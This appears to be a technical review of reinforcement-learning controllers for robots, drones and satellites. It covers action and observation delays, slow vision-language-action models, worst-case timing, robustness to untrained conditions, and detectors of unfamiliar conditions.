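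Lee and colleagues combined this agent with BPQL and tested it with random delays drawn uniformly from one step to a maximum. On Ant, it averaged 3,680 with a maximum of 5 steps, 2,745 with 10 and 1,977 with 20. Ordinary BPQL averaged 3,762, 2,832 and 2,079 with constant delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The scores are close, which confirms that the agent turns a random delay into a constant one. With a maximum of 20 steps, the average delay is 10.5 steps, so the agent holds an observation for an average of 9.5 steps after it arrives.

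Across six tasks, the agent tested by Lee and colleagues had an average normalised score of 0.91 with a maximum delay of 5 steps and 0.81 with 10, well ahead of the methods they compared it with. Their table shows exceptions to their claim that it performed best on every task. The clearest is the inverted pendulum, a simple balancing task, where the agent averaged 567 with a maximum delay of 20 steps and a step-by-step forecaster averaged 934, close to the delay-free score of 964. An inverted pendulum has only four state variables, which are easy to predict, and it falls quickly if the response is late.

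### Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation

Wikman and colleagues wanted an agent that benefits when the delay is short. The difficulty is that part of the delay comes after the agent has computed its action, so the agent can't know how late the action will be. Their algorithm, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), prepares actions for every delay it expects, and a small device on the robot selects among them once the delay is known. It works like this:

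1. At each control step, the device measures the state and sends it to the agent. The message also contains the step number, the actions now waiting in the device's buffer, and the delay of the packet that those actions came from.
2. The agent replies with a packet that carries the same step number and a matrix of candidate actions. The first row is for a packet that arrives one step after the observation, the second row for one that arrives two steps after, and so on.
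3. When the packet arrives, the device subtracts the packet's step number from the current one. The result is the delay. The device copies the matching row into its buffer and applies the first action in it.
4. If no newer packet arrives at the next step, the device applies the next action in the row. When it reaches the end of the row, it repeats the last action.

The device uses only its own clock, so it does not need to share a clock with the agent.

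For example, if a car is drifting left at step 10, the agent sends a matrix of steering angles that turn it right. The correction has to be larger if it starts later.

| If the packet arrives at | On arrival | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 11 | 2° | 1° | 0° |
| step 12 | 3° | 1° | 0° |
| step 13 | 4° | 2° | 0° |

The packet arrives at step 12, so the car steers 3° to the right. The network then loses the packet based on step 11. Nothing new arrives at step 13, so the car steers 1°, the next angle in the row. The packet based on step 12 arrives at step 14. It is two steps old, so its second row replaces what is left in the buffer. The device ignores any packet older than the one it is using. It also ignores any packet that took longer than three steps, because the matrix has no row for that delay.

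To fill in the third row, the agent has to predict where the car will be at step 13. That depends on how the car steers at steps 10, 11 and 12, and the packets that determine this may still be on their way. ACDA assumes that those packets also take three steps, so the steering at steps 10, 11 and 12 comes from the third rows of the packets based on steps 7, 8 and 9, respectively. A learned model estimates the range of states that this steering could lead to, and the policy chooses an action to suit that range. The assumption is exactly right if the delay is constant, but it fails when the delay suddenly changes.

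### Tests with random and recorded delays

Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five simulated bodies with 5% noise in the actions and five patterns of delay. Two patterns alternate between periods of short and long delays. In the first, the delay is 1 or 2 steps most of the time and 22 to 24 steps the rest of the time. A third imitates packets waiting in a queue. For the other two, the researchers sent 100,000 packets between a laptop and a server over university WiFi, one every 8 milliseconds, and replayed the measured delays in the simulator.

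At least half the packets came back within one step, both in a library at lunchtime and in an office after hours. In the library, 1% took longer than 16 steps, and in both places the longest delay was 49 steps, or 392 milliseconds. Long delays came in clusters, which fits ACDA's assumption. The recordings used TCP, a protocol that resends lost data, so a lost packet appears in them as a long delay.

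The main comparison included BPQL and VDPO, which learns by imitating an expert trained without delay. Both methods need a constant delay, so Wikman and colleagues made them treat every delay as the longest one, or as the 99th percentile for the WiFi recordings. The table gives average returns with the library delays. Its last column shows the best return any constant-delay method achieved when it assumed a shorter delay, which the actual delay occasionally exceeded.

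| Body | ACDA | Best rival in the main comparison | Best rival assuming a shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,381 | 2,423 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 5,606 | 2,867 | 5,245 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,369 | 4,159 | 8,672 |
| Hopper | 3,203 | 2,825 | 3,062 |
| Walker2d | 4,425 | 2,696 | 4,800 |

In the main comparison, ACDA came first in 23 of the 25 combinations of body and delay pattern. Wikman and colleagues mention one exception, Ant with queueing delays, where BPQL averaged 3,074 and ACDA 2,898. Their full results contain a second, Hopper with the office delays, where ACDA averaged 3,176, behind VDPO (3,393) and BPQL (3,308).

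When the other algorithms could assume shorter delays, ACDA led in only 15 of the 25 cases. This count somewhat favors the other algorithms, since it uses the best of several attempts for them and a single attempt for ACDA. Still, much of ACDA's advantage in the main comparison came from the long delays the other algorithms assumed. A designer who knows the typical delay can close much of the gap by lowering the assumed delay, but can't tell in advance which value will work. On Ant with the library delays, for example, BPQL averaged 2,917 when it assumed a delay of 2 steps and −150 when it assumed 3.

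ACDA also depends on each delay being similar to the ones just before it. In ten further tests, Wikman and colleagues drew each delay independently of the last. ACDA came first in six of them, never by much more than 10%. In its worst case, on Ant, it averaged 1,886 against BPQL's 2,895.

Sending the matrix for Humanoid with delays of up to 32 steps takes about 4.5 megabytes a second, roughly a thousand times as much as sending single actions. In the researchers' code, one packet took 68 milliseconds to compute, which is longer than Ant's control period of 50 milliseconds. The simulator paused during this computation, so the published scores do not include any computing time beyond the injected delays. The researchers estimate that efficient code would take about 6 milliseconds, less than the shortest control period in their tests.

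### Bounded delays and average scores

Nearly all of these experiments assume a maximum delay. Wu and colleagues mostly used constant delays, and the conservative agent needs a maximum to work. ACDA can still work if its assumed maximum is wrong, but its matrix has a limited number of rows. With the library delays it had 16, so the device had to ignore about one packet in a hundred. At 125 packets a second, that is more than one a second on average, and many of them would come close together because long delays cluster. During a longer outage, the device keeps repeating the last action in its row. Repeating a leg movement in a simulator lowers the reward somewhat, but a car that holds its steering angle through a bend leaves the road. Most of the experiments used walking bodies, though Su and colleagues tested a delayed driving agent with a backup controller.

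Wikman and colleagues tested each policy 100 times during training, for ten episodes each time, and reported the highest of the 100 averages. These scores often overstate how well a policy performed over the whole run. When VDPO assumed a delay of 2 steps on HalfCheetah and the true delay sometimes jumped to 24, its performance collapsed during training, but the results table still shows a respectable 5,625 because it records only the best average. Choosing the best checkpoint is common in this field and does little harm to a ranking, since all the methods are treated alike, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to how a policy would behave day to day.

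On Humanoid, with delays that switched between 4 and 32 steps, ACDA averaged 3,726 with a standard deviation of 1,513, so some episodes must have scored well below the average. The main results tables in the four studies don't include the worst episode or the number of falls. Ten episodes would be too few to estimate a fall rate, because even if a robot stayed upright in all ten, its true rate could still be as high as one fall in every four episodes at the 95% confidence level.

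## Experiments with policies too slow for their control loop

In most experiments with delayed signals, the researchers chose the delay, and the simulator paused while the policy computed. A large policy can itself cause a delay by taking longer than one control period to compute an action. Several groups have built such policies and measured how well they control a robot or a simulated body despite the delay.

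### Why large robot policies are slow

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are among the slowest policies. They are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train them to imitate human demonstrations and sometimes improve them afterwards with reinforcement learning. A typical VLA has a backbone with billions of parameters that interprets the images and the instruction, and an action head that produces the movements.

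*Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared the inference times of four VLAs against a control period of 33 milliseconds, which is typical for robots that handle objects. One inference, or run of the network, took 117 to 396 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that fits on board a robot.

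Much of this time goes into repeated passes through the network. Many action heads start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over 4 to 10 passes. Each pass handles little data but has to fetch the network's parameters from memory again, so memory speed limits the pass more than arithmetic does. Other VLAs generate a movement piece by piece, as a chatbot generates text. OpenVLA, an older model of this kind, needs seven passes for one movement of a robot arm, and the last six took 141 of the total 210 milliseconds on the RTX 4090.

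The number of passes through the network affects latency more than the network's size. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLAs in 19 configurations. On the Jetson AGX Thor, a newer onboard computer, parameter count explained only 9% of the variation in latency. VLA-0, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, with 3.1 billion. VLA-0 needed 6.3 seconds per inference because it writes out 208 pieces of text.

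Most VLAs partly compensate for this by returning a chunk of several actions at once. Xu and colleagues count a VLA as keeping up if its inference time, divided by the number of actions in a chunk, is below the simulator's control period of 50 milliseconds. Ten of the 19 configurations passed on the Jetson. Yet the fastest inference took 77 milliseconds, so none of them could respond to a new observation within one control period. At one action per control period, a chunk of 50 actions lasts 2.5 seconds, and a robot that completes the chunk before taking another observation cannot respond to anything that happens during that time.

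Better software and smaller models narrow the gap. *Faster and Better?* (2026) measured π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, on an RTX 4090. Inference took 314 milliseconds on average without optimisation and 123 with the fastest of three acceleration settings. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a smaller model that runs 32 times a second on the same card, or once every 31 milliseconds. Onboard computers are slower. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts π0, the predecessor of π0.5, at 19 inferences a second on the Jetson Thor, excluding network delay.

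### Acting during inference

The simplest way to run a VLA is to stop the robot after each chunk and wait for the next one. In asynchronous inference, the VLA instead starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The robot then moves without pauses, but the new chunk is based on an older observation.

Jung and colleagues measured this trade-off in 43,200 episodes of simulated robot-arm tasks. GR00T N1.6, for example, produces chunks of 16 actions, and on the RTX 4090 they allowed it 214 milliseconds to compute each chunk. If inference starts when two actions are left, each action has to last 107 milliseconds to fill that time. If it starts when eight are left, each can last 27 milliseconds. With the shorter actions, the robot finished the longer tasks about three times as fast, but each new chunk was based on an observation eight actions old instead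 of two.

All four VLAs succeeded less often as the overlap grew. Between the smallest overlap (10% of a chunk) and the largest (50%), the success rate on the RTX 4090 fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and by 31 to 49 points for GR00T N1.6 and Cosmos-Policy. Jung and colleagues used the models as released, without further training to handle the delay.

### Computing the layers in parallel

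An ordinary network computes its layers one after another. If each of three layers takes 20 milliseconds, the network produces an action every 60 milliseconds, from an observation 60 milliseconds old. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav et al., 2025) runs all the layers at the same time on different observations. While the third layer processes the oldest observation, the second processes a newer one and the first processes the newest. The network then produces an action every 20 milliseconds. This design needs only one copy of the network, whereas staggered inference needs several to achieve the same rate.

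Each action still depends on an observation that is 60 milliseconds old. The researchers therefore add skip connections, which carry newer observations past some of the layers. Each action can then use information that is only 20 milliseconds old, but that information has gone through only one layer. In a maze, for instance, the network can work out the layout from older observations, which have passed through more layers, and the agent's position from the newest.

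The team tested the design on four simulated MuJoCo bodies, with each layer taking between one and four simulator steps. Agents with skip connections averaged 79% of the return that an ordinary agent earned without delay, and matched or beat agents without skip connections in nearly every test. On six simplified Atari games, the best version earned 52% of the delay-free return.

On HalfCheetah, with one step per layer, the agent's return was 7,892, compared with 11,739 for the delay-free agent. To test whether training caused the gap, the researchers made the same network imitate a delay-free policy that scored about 11,000. It reached only 7,590, so the limit is probably how little processing the newest observation receives on the short path. On Ant, skip connections improved the score even without delay, so part of the gain there is unrelated to timing.

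The networks that controlled the simulated bodies and games had at most five layers, and the speed measurements come from different networks. On a data-centre graphics processor, running layers in parallel made a 100-layer network 350% faster, but on an ordinary processor the gain was 6% for 10 layers and almost nothing for more than 20. Anokin and colleagues also assumed that every layer always takes the same time, and left varying times to future work.

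### Planning several actions at a time

Some controllers are slow because they plan, using a model of the machine to simulate many possible sequences of actions and then choosing the best one. *RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) tested such planners on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging from its end. The controller has to swing the pendulum upright and keep it there, sending the motor a new command every 20 milliseconds.

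The RT-HCP algorithm plans five actions ahead. It searches in three rounds of 500 candidate sequences each, and a learned policy supplies 50 of the candidates so that the search finds a good one sooner. The search takes 36 milliseconds, or almost two control periods. The controller therefore stores the planned actions in a buffer, and the motor carries out at least two of them while the planner computes the next plan. The planner uses the states measured during its last computation and the actions still in the buffer to predict where the pendulum will be when the new plan takes effect.

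The team gave the same buffer to two existing planners, RT-TDMPC and RT-PETS. TD3, a policy network that does no planning, was fast enough without one.

| Method | Inference time | Fewest actions per plan | Training steps needed to learn the task | Time to swing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 16 ms | 1 | 160,000 | 2.45 s |
| RT-TDMPC | 47 ms | 3 | 100,000 | 2.28 s |
| RT-PETS | 156 ms | 8 | did not learn it | never |
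| RT-HCP | 36 ms | 2 | 60,000 | 1.67 s |

RT-HCP needed 20 minutes of training on the pendulum. RT-PETS predicted the pendulum's motion more accurately than RT-TDMPC but never got it upright, which El Asri and colleagues attribute to its long inference time. This is plausible because RT-PETS had to commit to 160 milliseconds of actions at a time, but the planners also differ in other ways. Each method was trained only once, and the team did not report how the planners perform without the buffer.

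The minimum buffer of two actions lasts 40 milliseconds, which leaves little margin because RT-HCP's inference time was 36 milliseconds with a spread of 4. A designer can add margin by having the controller execute more actions from each plan, but the later actions then depend more on the model's predictions.

### Fine-tuning large policies while they act

Reinforcement learning can make a VLA more reliable, but asynchronous inference interferes with the learning. The robot's current action was chosen for an earlier state, so the learning algorithm may evaluate the action against the wrong state. Two research groups published remedies in August and September 2026.

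Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, leave the VLA unchanged and train a small policy to choose the random numbers from which the action head starts, since different starting numbers lead to different movements. Like a policy with state augmentation, the small policy receives the observation from the start of inference and the actions that the robot will carry out during inference. It also receives a newer observation, which is possible because the action head needs its starting numbers only when the backbone has finished.

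They tested the method with π0.5 on a two-armed robot that acts 60 times a second. Inference took 10 control steps (167 milliseconds), and the second observation was 7 steps old when the new chunk began. The robot had to plug in a power connector, put a shoe into a narrow bag, and pick up a bag with both arms and set it down straight. The success rate rose from about 40% to nearly 100% on all three tasks within 100 to 125 training episodes. The same learning method without the extra inputs struggled to reach 80% on the connector and the bag, and took almost twice as long to learn the shoe task.

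The list of pending actions accounted for much of the improvement. Without the second observation, the small policy did about as well on two tasks, but it never became reliable at placing the bag. These success rates are averages over the last ten training episodes, too few to estimate a failure rate.

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use a newer observation still. Their method works in three steps:

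1. While the robot carries out the current chunk, the VLA proposes several candidates for the next one.
2. When the new chunk is due, a small edit policy adjusts each candidate, within set limits, to fit the latest observation.
3. A critic scores the original and adjusted candidates, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

The robot acted 30 times a second. The VLA took 67 milliseconds, and for three of the four tasks the researchers added 100 milliseconds to imitate a slower computer or a larger model. They limited training to ten minutes of robot data per task. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials.

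| Task | VLA latency | Before reinforcement learning | After, with pauses between chunks | After, acting during inference | After, acting during inference with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a block off a turning plate | 67 ms | 19 | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| Balance a ball on a plate | 167 ms | 8 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Take an object from a moving arm | 167 ms | 10 | 19 | 27 | 30 |
| Kick a ball past a moving defender | 167 ms | 13 | 17 | 26 | 28 |

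Dong and colleagues emphasise the rise in success rate from 42% to 97% between the first and last columns of results, which includes everything the robot gained from reinforcement learning. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the edits better, because the robot keeps moving in both. Between those columns, successes rise from 100 to 116 out of 120 trials. A small, fast policy that learned without a VLA averaged only 4.5 successes in 30, so speed alone was not enough.

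The edit policy adjusts once per chunk, so the robot does not correct for anything that happens later in the chunk. The added delay was constant, so the trials did not test how the robot handles jitter. Even with 30 successes out of 30, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten, at the 95% confidence level.

### Typical times and worst cases

Each of these methods needs enough actions in reserve to last until the next inference finishes. The number needed depends on the worst-case execution time, the longest time the program can take on a given processor. But most published latencies are averages or medians. Xu and colleagues, for example, report the median of up to 100 runs, after discarding 20 warm-up runs.

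The 31 milliseconds reported for TurboVLA is the median of 50 runs and excludes input preparation and communication. About half of all runs take longer than the median, so a median just below a control period of 33 milliseconds doesn't show how many runs finish in time. Fifty runs are also too few to catch rare delays.

Other programs on the same computer can cause such delays. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran a small image classifier on a Jetson computer with a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The classifier competes for the processor as a control policy would. On the main processor, it took 14.5 milliseconds on average when nothing else was running. With a 25% load from other programs, the average was 33 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of runs took more than 111 milliseconds. Under a heavier mix of work, the average reached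 104 milliseconds. The classifier's outputs did not change, so testing only its accuracy would not have revealed the delays.

The classifier's average time stayed at about 10.6 milliseconds when it ran on the computer's graphics processor under the same loads. Running four other networks on the graphics processor did not slow it either. Swami notes that the graphics processor version also used different software and lower numerical precision, so the choice of processor may not explain the whole difference.

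*DARIS* (2025), which presents a scheduler for graphics processors, explains that networks running side by side compete for resources, so their execution times vary and worst-case estimates become far too cautious. Running one network at a time makes the timing predictable, but the processor gets less work done.

When a VLA runs on a graphics processor, the main processor still prepares the camera images. When Xu and colleagues optimised GR00T N1.7, this preparation's share of the inference time rose from 12% to 39% because the other steps had become faster. A larger share of the inference time therefore depended on the main processor, where Swami found the large delays.

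### Counting missed deadlines

The usual measure of lateness is the deadline miss rate, the share of jobs that finish after their deadline. The rate depends on which deadline the researchers choose. In DARIS, a job is late if it hasn't finished by the time the next one is due.

*R³* (Li, Samanta and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for robots that continue reinforcement learning on their own computers after deployment. The system sets a deadline for the whole training run, gives each part a proportional share of the time, and counts the parts that finish late. When training falls behind schedule, it processes more data at once to catch up. On simple control tasks, it improved the miss rate by 15.0% and 1.7% on two onboard computers and by 7.8% on a desktop computer, compared with standard settings. These figures measure delays in training, which postpone improvements to the policy,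 rather than delays in inference, which postpone the next action.

How missed deadlines are spread over time matters as well as how many there are. At 50 actions a second, a miss rate of 1% means one late action every two seconds on average. If the misses are spread out, the robot repeats its previous action for an extra 20 milliseconds each time. If ten come in a row every 20 seconds, the miss rate is still 1%, but the robot goes 200 milliseconds without a new command.

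### A satellite controller with a calculated bound

A small policy on a simple processor can have a guaranteed limit on how long it takes to choose an action. *Feasibility of Deep Reinforcement Learning for the real-time attitude control* (Pérez-Muñoz, López-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller built at the Technical University of Madrid for the UPMSat-2 satellite. The policy reads the Earth's magnetic field and switches electromagnets on and off to control how the satellite turns. It acts every two seconds and has 100 milliseconds to choose each action.

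The timing of such a network is easier to analyse than that of most programs because its parameters are frozen and each inference is a bounded series of matrix calculations. The team converted the policy to C code for a 168-megahertz processor similar to the one planned for the next satellite. An analysis tool found that the longest possible path through the code takes 12,421,975 cycles, or 73.9 milliseconds. In thousands of measured inferences, the average maximum was 9.72 milliseconds.

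The calculated limit is more than seven times the measured time, partly because the tool includes paths that the program may never take. Even so, the limit of 73.9 milliseconds is within the policy's deadline. It excludes any interruptions from the satellite's other tasks, and the team plans a fuller analysis when the new hardware is available. In a test with the real processor and a simulated satellite, the policy controlled the rotation about as well as it had in pure simulation.

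A calculation like this is much harder for a VLA. The parameters of GR00T N1.7 alone take about 6 gigabytes, roughly 17,000 times as much as the satellite's whole program, and the model runs on processors whose timing is hard to predict. Special hardware could help. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a neural-network processor in which each core has its own local memory and a fixed schedule determines when data arrives there. Designers can then calculate a limit for the whole network from the limits of its parts, though they must still assume the worst case for main memory.

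The robot experiments rely on measured times instead. Jung and colleagues, who were more careful than most, averaged the slowest response from each episode and added 50%, but a slower response is still possible. Zhu's and Dong's teams showed that robots can perform well when inference takes about as long as expected. Their success rates do not show how often a robot would run out of queued actions before inference finished, or what it would do then.

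## Experiments with conditions the policy was not trained on

A policy can fail even when its actions arrive on time if the machine or its surroundings no longer match the training simulator. To measure the effect of a mismatch, researchers train a policy, freeze it, and run it in an altered simulator. They might add weight, reduce friction, make the sensors noisier, weaken the motors or make other drivers behave differently. They then compare the policy's performance in the altered and original simulators. Because the policy no longer learns, any consistent difference comes from the change.

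### Changed observations and changed responses

Some changes in conditions affect what the policy observes. If a car's speed sensor is noisy, it gives inaccurate readings, but the car still responds to the steering as before. Other changes affect how the environment responds to the policy's actions. With worn tyres, the sensors are accurate but the same steering angle turns the car less.

In a closed loop, a small error of either kind can grow. Suppose a steering fault pushes a car 5 centimetres to the left at every step, and the policy removes 20% of the existing offset each time. At that rate, the offset would level off at 25 centimetres. But if the car never strayed more than 20 centimetres from the lane's centre during training, by the eighth step it is in states the policy was not trained on. If the policy removes only 10% of the offset there, the car drifts towards 50 centimetres, and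 if it removes none, the car leaves the lane.

A test that alters only recorded data cannot reproduce this effect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests fault detectors on a simulated lunar lander in two ways. For sensor faults, it alters the recording of a normal flight. For faults such as a stuck engine, it applies the fault during the flight, so the policy has to react to the consequences.

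### A satellite with noisy sensors

In *Application of deep reinforcement learning for attitude control of a satellite*, Loettgen, Ceriotti and colleagues (2022) trained policies to turn a simulated 6-kilogram satellite to a target orientation within 100 seconds. They trained some policies in an ideal simulator and others with sensor noise, altered inertia or both. Inertia here is the satellite's resistance to turning, which depends on how its mass is distributed. They repeated each kind of training ten times and tested every policy in 1,000 episodes under each condition.

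The policies trained in the ideal simulator had a median pointing error of 0.12°. Changing the inertia made little difference, but the changes were small, equivalent to placing a half-kilogram mass a few centimetres off centre. Sensor noise raised the median error to 1.64°, well above the 0.25° limit for earning a bonus in training.

Some of that error may have been unavoidable. The simulated satellite tracked its orientation by adding up its gyroscope readings, so errors in the readings accumulated, and even a perfect controller would have pointed the satellite slightly off target. The baseline was the same policy without noise. Comparing the policy with a classical controller that used the same noisy sensors would have shown how much of the error came from the policy.

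Under all four conditions, including the one without noise, policies trained with noise pointed less accurately than those trained without it. Loettgen and colleagues explain that the policy received only the current measurement, so it lacked the information to average out the noise over time.

### An underwater vehicle with a limited rudder

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, compared four learned controllers with a classical one at the University of Hertfordshire. The classical controller used linear-quadratic-integral control (LQI), which uses a linear model of the machine to calculate how strongly to respond to each measurement and to the accumulated past error. The designer chooses weights that balance accuracy against control effort, and the learned controllers' reward used the same balance.

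In the hardest test, the controllers had to steer a simulated underwater vehicle through a much larger turn than usual. The test limited how far and how fast the rudder could move and added a lag that the controllers' models did not include. It also introduced a steady disturbance after 15 seconds and sensor noise after 20. The learned controllers had not been trained for these conditions.

In the table, overshoot is how far the vehicle turned past its target heading. The delay margin is the smallest added delay that makes the closed loop unstable.

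| Controller | Overshoot, normal | Overshoot, hard test | Delay margin, normal | Delay margin, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 5.5% | unstable | 0.69 s | none |
| DDPG | 10.1% | 57.9% | 0.35 s | 0.16 s |
| TD3 | 8.6% | 46.5% | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| PPO | 9.9% | 23.3% | 0.38 s | 0.37 s |
| TD-MPC2 | 3.9% | 20.0% | 0.42 s | 0.22 s |

All four learned controllers stayed stable, while LQI swung back and forth more and more widely. Agyei and colleagues attribute this to windup. When the rudder reaches its limit, the heading error persists and LQI keeps adding it up, so it continues to steer hard long after it should have stopped. The LQI controller in this test lacked anti-windup, the standard remedy, which limits the accumulated error while the actuator is at its limit.

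Agyei and colleagues also used the same LQI weights for every machine, and acknowledge that these may not have been the best for each one. For each learning algorithm, they trained five controllers and reported the best. The result therefore shows that learned controllers can outlast a basic linear controller, but the researchers say it does not show that they are better than methods designed for such conditions.

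Three of the four learned controllers lost about half or more of their delay margin in the hard test. A machine in unfamiliar conditions may therefore tolerate less delay in its actions, even if its computer is just as fast.

In other tests the classical controller was more robust. For a machine made of two masses joined by a spring, the researchers calculated that the learned controllers would become unstable if the machine responded between 18% and 39% more strongly than expected, while LQI could tolerate a response 11 times as strong as expected. These margins come from linear theory, so for a neural network they describe only its behaviour near one operating point.

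### How the baseline affects the result

Other comparisons also depend on how well the classical controller is tuned and how accurate its model is. *Control of a Twin Rotor using Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2025) used the Ziegler–Nichols method, an old rule of thumb, to tune a PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulation and its rate of change. The PID controller oscillated more than the learned controller in simulated wind. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a classical controller that used the exact equations of a simulated underwater robot followed its path at least as well as the best learned controllers, with no training. A real robot's equations are never exact, so this controller had an unrealistic advantage.

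*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) identifies three common biases in favour of reinforcement learning in studies of small drones, any one of which can produce a misleading result. The learned controller often has better access to the objective, to representative data for tuning, and to information about the path ahead.

Learned and model-based controllers can also fail in different ways. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) tested one of each by pushing a simulated drone as it descended, with observations delayed by 20 milliseconds. The learned policy recovered very well from pushes far beyond those in its training, up to a limit. The model-based planner performed more evenly across the range of pushes, but the drone often hit the ground too hard.

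A learning algorithm can tune a conventional controller instead of running the machine itself. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the settings that a learning algorithm had found for a simulated industrial plant and used them in a PID controller. The PID controller matched the best learned controller without the occasional failures of learned control.

### Training across many simulators

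Domain randomisation is the most common way to prepare a policy for unfamiliar conditions. The training program repeatedly changes the simulator's settings, for example by drawing a new mass, friction and sensor delay for each episode, so the policy is trained to work across the whole range.

*GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a simulated drone, one with fixed settings and one with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10%. During training, the second policy scored 7% less than the first. In 1,000 test episodes with varied settings, it averaged 643 against the first policy's 440, which is 46% more.

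A policy trained on a wider range of conditions has to fly more cautiously. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies to fly two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers, through a series of gates. They varied the simulated drone's properties by 0% to 30%, and also trained one general policy on a range that covered both drones. The table shows averages from 1,000 simulated runs of up to 12 seconds.

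| Variation in training | Gates passed, 3-inch drone | Crashes, 3-inch drone | Gates passed, 5-inch drone | Crashes, 5-inch drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 0.6% | 59 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 46 | 0.3% | 55 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 43 | 0.0% | 58 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 41 | 0.0% | 49 | 0.1% |
| General policy | 40 | 5.4% | 52 | 1.2% |

Training with more variation generally made the policies slower but less likely to crash. The specialised policies crashed in at least 99.8% of runs on the other drone, even with 30% variation, because the two drones' properties differed too much. Randomisation helped the policies within or near the range they had trained on, but not far outside it.

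The simulated scores were also a poor guide to how much variation was needed in training. The policy trained without variation for the 3-inch drone tied for the most gates passed in simulation, but it passed only 5 to 7 gates on the real drone, while the policy trained with 10% variation passed 38 or 39.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained on widely different machines may favour actions that are safe on all of them, and so be too cautious on the actual one. Su and colleagues described the same problem for policies trained to allow for the longest delay. The 2026 text recommends measuring the machine's important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies doing this automatically by fitting the range of settings to data recorded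 on the real machine.

### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to find the pushes that knock a robot over, which random variation may seldom produce. Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues used this method in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) for a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall that acts 50 times a second. They first trained the walking policy for 1,000 rounds. They then froze it and trained the adversary for 200 rounds to destabilise the robot by pushing its feet and distorting its speed commands and its sense of which way is down. Next they froze the adversary and trained the walking policy against it for another 200 rounds. They repeated this alternation five times.

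In one simulated test, the researchers disturbed the speed commands at random while the robot tried to walk forward. At the lowest level of disturbance, the policy with adversarial training succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, and the policy without it succeeded in all 100. At the highest level, they succeeded in 73 and 12 runs, respectively.

The adversary had also distorted the commands during training, so this disturbance was not entirely new. A steady force on the robot's torso was less familiar, because the adversary had pushed only the feet. In tests with forces of up to 30 newtons in different directions, adversarial training raised the average time before a fall from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds. Each run stopped at 10 seconds, which limited the possible improvement. Before adversarial training, a more accurate model of the robot's leg linkages had made a larger difference, raising the average from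 4.77 to 8.48 seconds.

Adversarial training can also target the states in which a policy is most vulnerable. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attacker to find these states in a humanoid robot and disturb it there. *ADAPT* (2026) instead gives the policy a continuous estimate of the forces acting on the robot's joints. This improved a humanoid's walking under pushes, including some larger than those in training. Such an estimate could reduce the performance lost to caution, since the policy can respond to a disturbance when it occurs instead of preparing for it all the time.

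### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

No training range covers every condition, so engineers add monitors that raise an alarm when conditions look unfamiliar. A monitor calculates a score at every step and compares it with a threshold. Some monitors score only the observation, by its distance from the observations in normal runs. Others predict the next state from the present state and the action, and score the prediction error. The second type can detect that a car is turning less than it should, even if its position and speed look normal.

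In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a changed step higher than a normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best detector's result for six of the changes. Each episode lasted 334 steps after the change, and the researchers counted a missed change as a delay of 334 steps.

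| Change | Best AUROC | Average steps before that detector's alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements larger than expected | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements growing gradually larger | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 323 |
| Unusual response to one action only | 0.636 | 334 |

Sensor noise was easy to detect, but changes in the lander's response often went unnoticed until the episode was nearly over. The best detector for the last four changes used prediction errors. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal runs, which kept false alarms rare but made the alarm very late. For the larger movements, another detector had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised the alarm after 27 steps.

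Delayed observations scored low, which confirms that stale data can look normal. A designer should therefore use time stamps to catch late data, rather than a general detector of unusual inputs.

### False alarms and warning time

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. At 50 checks a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. An average of one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 180,000.

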